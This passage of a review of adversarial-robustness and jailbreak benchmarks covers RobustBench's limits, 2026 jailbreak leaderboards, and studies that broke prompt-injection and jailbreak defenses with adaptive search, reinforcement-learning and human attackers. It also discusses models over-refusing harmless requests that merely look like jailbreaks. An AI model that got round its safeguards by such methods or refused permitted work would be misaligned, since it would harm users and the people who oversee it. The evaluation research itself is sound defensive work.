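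To find out why the plateau might exist, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three team members labeled the altered images with about 64 percent accuracy, about 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people labeled all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted plateau.

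Bartoldson and colleagues used these labels and GPT-4's to classify 727 of the altered pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly matched their official labels. In 39 percent of these, most of the human labelers made the same mistake as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people.

The perturbation limit of 8/255 was supposed to be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, but that assumption seems to have become less accurate as the models improved. Earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, presumably because robust networks rely more on features that people also use. The benchmark therefore counts some reasonable answers as errors, so 100 percent accuracy is the wrong target.

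Without the 727 invalid images, the record model's score rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the test. This would be hard to standardize because the attack produces different images for each network, so the same original image may become invalid in an attack on one network but stay clear in an attack on another. The study had only three human labelers, all from the research team, so 727 is a rough estimate.

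*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, calls CIFAR-10 robustness still unsolved and tests whether models that process both pictures and text resist attacks better when they do more computation before answering. The extra computation helped mainly when the model already had some robustness from its training. In one experiment, a prompt told the model to ignore text in a picture while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, but it did not help the model without adversarial training, which the attacker broke within 300 steps. The CIFAR-10 ranking covers small image classifiers, so it won't show any progress from this line of work.

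### Does a higher score mean anything else?

Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on three collections of images that differ from the training data in ordinary ways: corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, a newly collected test set, and pictures of the same classes from another source. Robust accuracy also carried over from the original images to these collections. The ranking therefore reflects more than one set of photographs. But robust accuracy often rises with ordinary accuracy, as they note, so the correlation doesn't show that robustness itself caused the improvement.

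Adversarial training improves accuracy on average across the full set of image corruptions, but heavy fog can be an exception. In an example from their project page, Croce and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier with three robust ones on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary classifier is 74.4 percent accurate, while the robust ones score 38.8, 22.0 and 31.1 percent. The 38.8 percent score belongs to the one with the lowest robust accuracy of the three, so a user who mainly cares about fog would choose badly by following the ranking.

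Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) challenge the setting more directly in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that attacks with a limit of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognize AutoAttack's altered images almost perfectly. Other attacks are much harder to detect and succeed about as often. They also find that results on CIFAR-10's small images don't generalize well to higher resolutions, where gradient-based attacks seem even easier to detect.

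The argument about detectors is weaker than it looks, because AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. Adaptive attacks have broken several published detectors, and an attacker who knew about a simple one would probably try to get past it. The argument about resolution is harder to answer, because most of the record described above comes from pictures 32 pixels wide, although RobustBench has a separate ranking for ImageNet, which has larger photographs, with a limit of 4/255. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues reported also support the view that 8/255 is too large a change for pictures 32 pixels wide.

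Each score in the ranking also covers only one type of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the ranking under three ways of measuring the size of a change, and reports that this exposes worst-case failures that would otherwise stay hidden. A rise from 44 to 74 percent is real progress against changes of up to 8/255, but it doesn't show similar progress against an attacker who can choose the type of change.

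The robust accuracy column also doesn't show how much a defense lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary model and about 8 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models were still about 6 points behind the best ordinary model. RobustBench lists accuracy on unaltered images, but readers have to look elsewhere for the accuracy an undefended model could have achieved.

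### What RobustML's failure shows

The RobustML website listed defenses with the robustness their designers claimed. It relied on outside experts rather than a standard attack to test those claims, and anyone could submit an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues call it a valuable contribution, but it received too few evaluations to stay current.

This is the closest available comparison to a controlled test of a fixed attack against adaptive attacks alone. It appears to favor the fixed attack, but the two websites also differed in other ways. The RobustBench team tests every new entry itself. RobustBench groups entries by threat model and ranks them, which gives designers a reason to enter. It excludes the defenses that take the most work to attack. It also started with the results of a large study, because its predecessor was a leaderboard for AutoAttack.

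RobustML seems to have lacked incentives for contributors rather than people able to carry out adaptive attacks. The teams that broke published defenses in 2018 and 2020 reported their results in research papers, which bring a researcher more credit than an entry on a website. Paying experts to attack each new defense might have kept RobustML current, but it would have cost much more.

RobustBench hasn't attracted many successful adaptive attacks either. Of the 98 defended models in its CIFAR-10 ranking, 16 have a best known accuracy below AutoAttack's figure, and 12 of those lower figures come from the models' designers. Some outsiders may have tried and failed to improve on AutoAttack, and the table wouldn't show those attempts. Still, if the leaderboard had depended on volunteers, most of its entries would probably have no independent test.

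The comparison supports the claim that keeping a current record of many defenses requires someone to test each one routinely, and that an automatic attack is the way that takes the least work. It doesn't show that researchers needed the record to make progress. Adversarial training and the use of extra data both predate RobustBench, and the top score had already reached 65.87 percent in the month when Croce and colleagues released their paper on the leaderboard. Almost three quarters of the improvement since 2018 therefore happened without it.

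That doesn't prove the leaderboard was useless, because early gains are often easier than later ones. Earlier researchers also shared a good deal, including the CIFAR-10 images and, in most cases, the limit of 8/255. So the timing is some evidence against the need for a public ranking, but it doesn't show that researchers could have done without a common task.

### Language-model leaderboards in 2026

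Several organizations now rank language models by how well they resist attacks. The most detailed results come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, which launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as a persona, an encoding, or a fictional technical manual with gaps for the model to fill. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They used the jailbreaks with 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these five domains.

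| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, since the search may have missed a universal jailbreak. All the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's replies, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They note, however, that such methods work especially well against the most robust models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

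The judge may also make the counts too low. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of safe replies but missed 23.6 percent of real successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every attack, and each request received one reply, a jailbreak that worked on 95 percent of requests would score about 73 percent, below the 75 percent threshold.

The leaderboard clearly compares companies in one month but shows hardly any trend. Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or their successors, so the test can't show whether the successors are more robust. For biological requests, the expert attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other domains they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

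Other leaderboards have similar limits as records of progress:

- Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report the first complete edition of an industry benchmark, which covers eight open models. Later editions could show a trend.
- Scale Labs ranks models by the number of harmful replies to 1,000 adversarial prompts, and says that it aims to measure the community's progress. Scale AI also has a newer test, FORTRESS, with about as many expert-written prompts, which checks in addition whether safeguards block useful answers.
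- *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a leaderboard for AI agents based on a month-long competition. People made more than 2 million attempts and got every agent to violate its policies.
- Cisco keeps a leaderboard that it updates on a rolling basis.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* come closest to a continuous record. The security company publishes a new ranking every month, with a chart of each provider's best model over time. The chart includes only models that reached each month's top ten, so it can't show how other models are doing. The November 2026 edition doesn't suggest steady improvement from one generation to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 91.78, lower than the older Sonnet 5 at 98.00, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.00, lower than Opus 5 at 93.05.

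A month-to-month change in one model's score would also be hard to interpret. The attacks may have changed or the company may have altered its model, and readers couldn't tell which from the score alone.

RobustBench avoids this ambiguity because it keeps the models. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, researchers could run it on networks from 2018 and compare old and new defenses on the same scale, and they could do the same with a better attack. FAR.AI plans to add new attacks as they appear, but it tests commercial models that their owners may change or withdraw, so it may be unable to run the new attacks on the old models. For a record over time, being able to retest old models may matter more than keeping the attack the same.

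The clearest trend for language models so far comes from expert testers rather than a leaderboard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff try to break each new system. Over six months, the time they needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although they still broke every system they tested. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, so Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

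These testers adapt their attacks to each system, but the same organization does the testing each time and measures the result in hours of expert work. This is evidence that a field can observe progress without a fixed attack. The record is much more limited than RobustBench's, because it covers only some models over half a year and the result depends on the testers' skill. If the testers became more skilled over those six months, the times understate how much the safeguards improved, but outsiders can't check this by repeating the test.

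## Tuning defenses to the test

RobustBench's top score rose from 44 to 74 percent in six years, but a score can rise without the models becoming harder to attack. When people compete on a number, they find ways to raise it, and some of those ways don't improve the quality it was supposed to measure. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once governments used them to steer policy. Croce and colleagues foresaw this danger for their leaderboard, and invite outside attacks partly to stop new defenses from adapting too closely to AutoAttack.

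A defense can score too well because it was the luckiest of many entries, because its designers trained it on the attacks in the test, or because it benefits from a blind spot, a kind of adversarial example that the test's attack can't find. There is good evidence that heavy use damages machine learning benchmarks less than theory suggests, but that evidence concerns luck much more than blind spots.

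### The luckiest of twenty entries

Suppose twenty defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 50 percent, and a test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points. On average, the largest of the twenty errors will be 1.87 standard deviations, or 9.3 points. The winner will therefore tend to score about 59 percent although it is no better than the others, and on a fresh test it will tend to fall back to 50. With a hundred defenses, the winner's expected error grows to 12.5 points.

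If the defenses really differ, the winner is usually one of the better ones, but its score is still too high. For example, if their true values also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will typically score about 13 points above the average defense, and half of that lead will be luck.

A team that tries twenty versions of its own defense and publishes the best one gets the same advantage, and readers don't see the other nineteen. For this reason, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says that test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

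Luck matters less on larger tests. With JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and a success rate near 50 percent, chance produces a standard deviation of 5 points. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 points, so the best of twenty entries would gain only about 0.9 points from luck. Both calculations somewhat overstate the effect, because some of the luck is common to all defenses given the same test. An unusually easy set of requests, for example, raises every score without favoring any one defense.

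### What retests of ordinary benchmarks found

The calculation assumes that all the entries arrive at once. But as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains, researchers can see how earlier models scored before they design the next one, so they could gradually fit their models to the peculiarities of one test set. After thousands of papers had used the same few image collections, many people suspected that this had happened.

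In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The better models also lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one widely used model fell from 93.0 to 84.9 percent and the best model from 98.4 to 95.5, widening the gap between them from 5.4 to 10.6 points.

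The later models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If researchers had been fitting the old images, these models should have lost the most, since they came out of the longest period of tuning. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found much the same in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data during a competition and uses the other part only once, to pick the winner. Fitting to the first part should produce a gap between the two scores. Among the top entries, the gap was typically less than 1 point. Two of the exceptions had very little independent data: one competition had only 90 examples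 in the first part, and another drew all its data from seven people. JailbreakBench is closer to these exceptions than to CIFAR-10 in how much independent data it has.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the training settings with the best test scores. This raised average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When they tuned every model this way, the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and two of the rankings each had one pair of adjacent models swap places.

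The result was less reassuring when only one model's settings came from the test data. In 18 of 40 cases, that model overtook at least one rival. A robustness leaderboard can easily contain both kinds of model, because some designers run the official attack hundreds of times while developing a defense and others run it once at the end. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only 30 random settings per search, whereas a person would use each result to choose the next setting.

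### Why an opponent changes the problem

Recht and colleagues asked whether a model that does well on one sample of photographs also does well on another sample of the same kind. A robust accuracy score has a further source of error, which a short formula can separate out. Let R(S, A) be a defense's accuracy on the test images S under the attack A. Let D stand for all images of that kind, and A* for the strongest attack the threat model allows. The test reports R(S, A), but the quantity of interest is R(D, A*). The difference between them is

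R(S, A) − R(D, A*) = [R(S, A) − R(D, A)] + [R(D, A) − R(D, A*)].

The first bracket is the error from testing on particular images, including the luck in the example of twenty defenses. The retests suggest that this error is usually small when the test set is large. The second bracket is the bias that Uesato and colleagues described in 2018, which comes from using a weaker attack than a real opponent might. Testing on new images does not reduce this bias. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy carries over to newly collected images, which is good evidence about the first bracket but none about the second.

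Tuning a defense to a known attack is easier than tuning it to a fixed test set. To fit 10,000 test images, a designer would have to learn thousands of separate peculiarities from scores that arrive slowly. One trick that works on every image, such as hiding the gradient, can be enough to defeat a known attack.

Rankings of defenses can also mislead. In the retests, every model faced the same new images, which were harder for all of them. An attacker chooses different inputs for each defense, so one defense may lose no accuracy while another loses most of it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for several natural changes. Adversarial changes don't follow this pattern. Ordinarily trained models usually have little or no robustness to them, while several special training methods provide some.

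### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an image defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds all the copies to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

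1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all the scores of that layer, so that every layer's favorite class gets zero.
2. For each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. It gives each class the third-highest of its remaining scores.

An attacker who fools only one or two layers therefore can't decide the result. The designers reported 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Attacks on the defense also produced patterns that looked to people like the attacker's target class, which was encouraging because this tends to happen with robust models.

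In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained their own copies of the defense with the designers' public code and attacked them on 100 images. In the fourth to sixth rows, each attack builds on the one in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
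| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Searching on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst case over this and another tailored attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then trying those examples on the original defense. CrossMax had been masking the gradient. AutoAttack had overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 51 points, more than five times the gain from luck in the example of twenty defenses.

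A standard check would have shown that the original attack was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues changed the last layer of the defense so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack code. A sound attack should find one every time, but this one succeeded only 60 percent of the time. Since the check tests the attack and not the defense, a benchmark could require it for every entry without prescribing which attack to use.

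The case is weaker evidence against RobustBench than against AutoAttack used alone. The defense relies on randomness, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it, and Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, were among the people who broke it. But excluding random defenses isn't enough. MeanSparse, which appeared in RobustBench's own tables, gained points under AutoAttack and lost them under a better attack. Language-model defenses have the same problem, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2025 by breaking twelve of them.

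Nothing suggests that Fort and Lakshminarayanan were aiming for a blind spot, and a designer can exploit one without meaning to. Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes to a network and keeps whichever scores best under AutoAttack. Ten of the changes make the network harder to attack and raise the score by 2 points each. Two others only mask the gradient but raise the score by 15 points each. The researcher will keep one of those two in good faith, and the more changes people try, the more likely someone is to find one like it.

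Fort found a mistake in the first version of the re-evaluation. The attack ran in several stages and measured the permitted change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the final change could be ten times too large. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate one checks them against the original defense. An adaptive attack can change with every defense while the program that checks the results against the rules stays the same.

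### When test prompts become training data

Training on the kind of attack used in the test isn't always a problem. Adversarial training does this, and its results have mostly held up. The attacks compute new changes for each image and each version of the network, so the network can't memorize a fixed set of them. Memorization is a greater risk with a collection of jailbreak prompts, because the prompts stay the same.

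The prompts are also easy to obtain. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found 1,803 replies to jailbreak prompts in JailbreakBench's public archive, all in plain text and 940 of them marked as successful. The paper warns that anyone can read the harmful replies, but anyone collecting training data can also copy them. Some developers deliberately train on test prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a training method that takes its jailbreak examples from HarmBench, and reports results on other collections. Testing on other collections is sound practice, but if someone later ran HarmBench on those models, the score would partly reflect their training on its examples.

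Training on published jailbreaks may well protect users, but it makes the old prompts less useful for measuring what would happen with new ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how well ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, classified 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The model with the best overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but 33.8 percent of the new ones. For one of IBM's guard models, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points.

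Scores could have dropped because the filters had memorized the public prompts or because the new prompts were harder. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, while the public set included 500 ordinary conversations that a filter only had to let through. Recht and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with their new photographs and resolved it by comparing older and newer models. Young made no such comparison and did not inspect the filters' training data. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a filter's score on public prompts can be a very poor guide to its performance on new ones.

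### Refusing the look of a jailbreak

A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. If most known jailbreaks use role-play or odd formatting, refusing every prompt with those features will block them, but it will also block harmless requests, such as a novelist asking for a villain's monologue. An attacker who finds a jailbreak without those features may still get through.

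Maple and colleagues raise this possibility in their report on the MLCommons benchmark, where three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the same requests without a disguise. They recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of usefulness, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe. A more specific check would be to put harmless requests into the same disguises and see whether the model refuses those too, which would show that it is reacting to the disguise.

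The wording of the request can have a similar effect. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that refusals on HarmBench and the older AdvBench collection depend heavily on openly alarming language, which real attackers have good reason to avoid.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Sometimes a safety score rises because models have become more capable. To test how often this happens, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of many models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score per model. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by ability. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, they say that around half of the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general ability. A company could present an improvement on one of these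 as safety research when it had only trained a larger model.

More capable models scored higher on some of the robustness benchmarks. The correlation was 81.5 percent for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, and 97.9 percent for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult. But for three sets of jailbreaks it ranged from −28 to −43 percent, and for PGD attacks on image classifiers it was −42 percent, so more capable models did slightly worse, if anything. With only 26 chat models, the weaker jailbreak correlations could be due to chance.

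Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed collections may be more prone to this problem than attacks computed for each model. That fits the image results, but the jailbreaks in their study were also ready-made prompts, taken from HarmBench. How a test defines success may matter more. ANLI and ImageNet-A score models on correct answers, which more capable models give more often. A jailbreak test scores them on refusals. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

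These correlations also depend on how developers trained the models in the sample. If developers start giving their most capable models much more safety training, jailbreak scores could rise with ability even if the benchmark doesn't change.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of benchmarks for AI agents, found that the choice of metric can determine how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with general capability. One of the benchmarks was R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test when the metric covered both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it covered just the safe ones.

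R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

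On AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, the safety score falls as an agent completes more of a harmful task. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models but was among the weakest on a test of science questions. Its high score may partly reflect harmful tasks that it tried and failed to complete. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, AgentHarm safety scores correlated negatively with performance on safe records in R-Judge (−0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

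### How long a benchmark stays informative

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 26 language-model benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users. One part of the rating, longevity, covers ways scores lose their meaning over time. Each possible failure starts with a likelihood of 1, and the raters estimate its severity. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, the severity is 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate limits such runs, which the raters think makes the failure 70 percent less likely, so the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

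On a scale from 0 to 100, AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28, and six scored zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to the benchmarks' purpose more than to carelessness. Academic researchers publish their test data so that others can reproduce the results, but this also lets developers train on it. HarmBench and JailbreakBench aren't among the 26, but both publish their requests and judges, which makes their results reproducible but would probably lower their longevity scores.

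The ratings are based on expert estimates, and some of the raters also worked on AILuminate. The team plans to let benchmark owners rate their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, which would make this rating easy to tune for too. There is little evidence so far that the longevity score predicts how long a benchmark lasts. Among seven benchmarks with a human score for comparison, models improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI test, the only one with a high longevity score. McGregor and colleagues say the sample is far too small for conclusions, and the ARC-AGI puzzles may also have been harder.

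## Outdated attacks and false confidence

A test can lose its value even if nobody tunes a defense to it. Suppose researchers collect 100 jailbreaks that work on the leading models of 2024. By 2026, developers have trained their models to refuse most of these, and attackers have moved on to other methods. A new model may then resist 98 of the 100 jailbreaks and still fail against a new one within minutes. Its score correctly describes how it handles attacks from 2024, but people may read the score as a measure of its current security. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) call this problem temporal staleness in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*.

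Attacks become outdated fastest when they are stored as fixed inputs, such as a list of prompts. A procedure like AutoAttack becomes outdated more slowly because it computes new inputs for each model.

### Twelve defenses under new attacks

To measure how misleading such scores can be, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used known attack prompts or general-purpose attack programs with little computation. For each defense, they instead chose the attack they thought most likely to work and ran it with a lot of computation.

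All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each comes to succeeding, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- A gradient attack computes which changes to the text would help. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on text and used one against only a single defense.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes the inputs, and training on the scores makes it better at writing them. It also receives the section of the defense's paper that explains the method.
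- In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded and how another model rated them. It may query the target up to 800 times.
- More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The defenses also fall into four groups. The first adds instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. The second trains the model on examples of attacks, and the third puts a separate filter in front of the model. The fourth relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for instance, runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still tries to take the same actions.

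| Defense | Approach | Attackers | Highest automated success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Search, people | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Search, people | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search, people | 96% |
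| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Search, people | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search, people | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search, people | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search, people | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Search, people | 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which replaced the user's. This accuracy was about as high as it was without the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

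The largest contrasts come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents that includes ready-made prompt injections. Against Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, the ready-made attack succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The MetaSecAlign paper reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96 percent.

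Knowing how a defense worked helped attackers but often wasn't essential. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker was told nothing about the defense, and 95 percent when the attacker knew its details. Most of the rise from near zero to 95 percent therefore came from a stronger general attacker that could learn from the defended system's replies.

The study by Nasr and colleagues doesn't show that every possible defense fails. They left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, because injections could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that these systems suit only a limited set of tasks. The search attack on filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. But people in the competition, who had less information, got past the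 filters too.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent.

The comparison favors people because it counts a scenario as broken if any of up to several hundred participants succeeded, whereas the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. These results are good evidence that a test with only automated attackers would have missed weaknesses in 2025, but weaker evidence that a typical expert beats a program. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was outperforming human contestants on competition scenarios.

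The competition also shows why an adaptive test can be hard to turn into a ranking. Against one model, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded with no defense and 43.7 percent with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. Participants differed in skill and had reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of a working attack, so the share of successful submissions depends heavily on who entered and how often they submitted.

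### A score of zero without a defense

The AgentDojo results include a clear case of an outdated attack. Nasr and colleagues ran the ready-made attack and the search on several models, with and without each defense. MetaSecAlign appears here as a model because it is a Llama model that its designers trained to resist injections.

| Model | Added defense | Ready-made attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
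| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | None | 5% | 96% |
| MetaSecAlign | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |

The ready-made attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defense. Even a useless defense would therefore get a perfect score if tested on that model with that attack. The attack's success rate was 0 percent against all seven added defenses on GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 47 to 81 percent of the time.

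The 1 percent figure for Spotlighting also depends on the model. It was measured on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the ready-made attack 95 percent of the time without the defense. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 points. A reader who sees "1 percent" without the undefended model's rate could easily credit Spotlighting with robustness that came from the model.

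### Does this refute common benchmarks?

Nasr and colleagues relied on common benchmarks themselves. They took their jailbreak requests from HarmBench and most of their prompt injection tasks from AgentDojo, and kept these fixed while changing the attacks. They regretted that the twelve defenses had "no unified evaluation procedure". They had to follow each paper's own test instead, and warned that the results shouldn't be used to rank the defenses.

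Eight of the twelve defenses can be roughly compared, though, because they faced the same search on the same AgentDojo tasks. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard was the most robust, with attacks succeeding 71 percent of the time compared with 100 percent for the undefended model. It also raised the median number of queries before a first success from 13 to 46. But the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74 percent. A designer could learn from this that PIGuard offers some protection but makes the agent much worse at ordinary tasks, which would be very hard to work out from eight papers with different tasks and models. Small differences between defenses mean little because each search ran only once.

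The study is therefore strong evidence that surviving a fixed attack doesn't prove robustness. It isn't evidence against shared tasks, threat models or metrics, or against a shared attack procedure that adjusts to each defense. Nasr and colleagues do, however, warn against making their own attacks a target for future defenses.

### JBShield

A later case shows that calling a test adaptive doesn't solve the problem. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) criticized earlier jailbreak defenses as "unable to withstand the test of time". The defense it proposed looks for two signals in the model's internal activity, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaking. If both are strong enough, the defense flags the prompt and steers the model toward a safe reply. Across five models and nine attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent. The paper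 concluded that the defense could "rapidly adapt to new jailbreak techniques".

The JBShield paper also reported a 0 percent success rate on Llama-3-8B for attacks meant to weaken the signal for harmful content and strengthen the one for jailbreaking. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the paper doesn't describe these attacks in detail and that they could find no public code for them. They built their own attacks on the same model, using 100 HarmBench requests.

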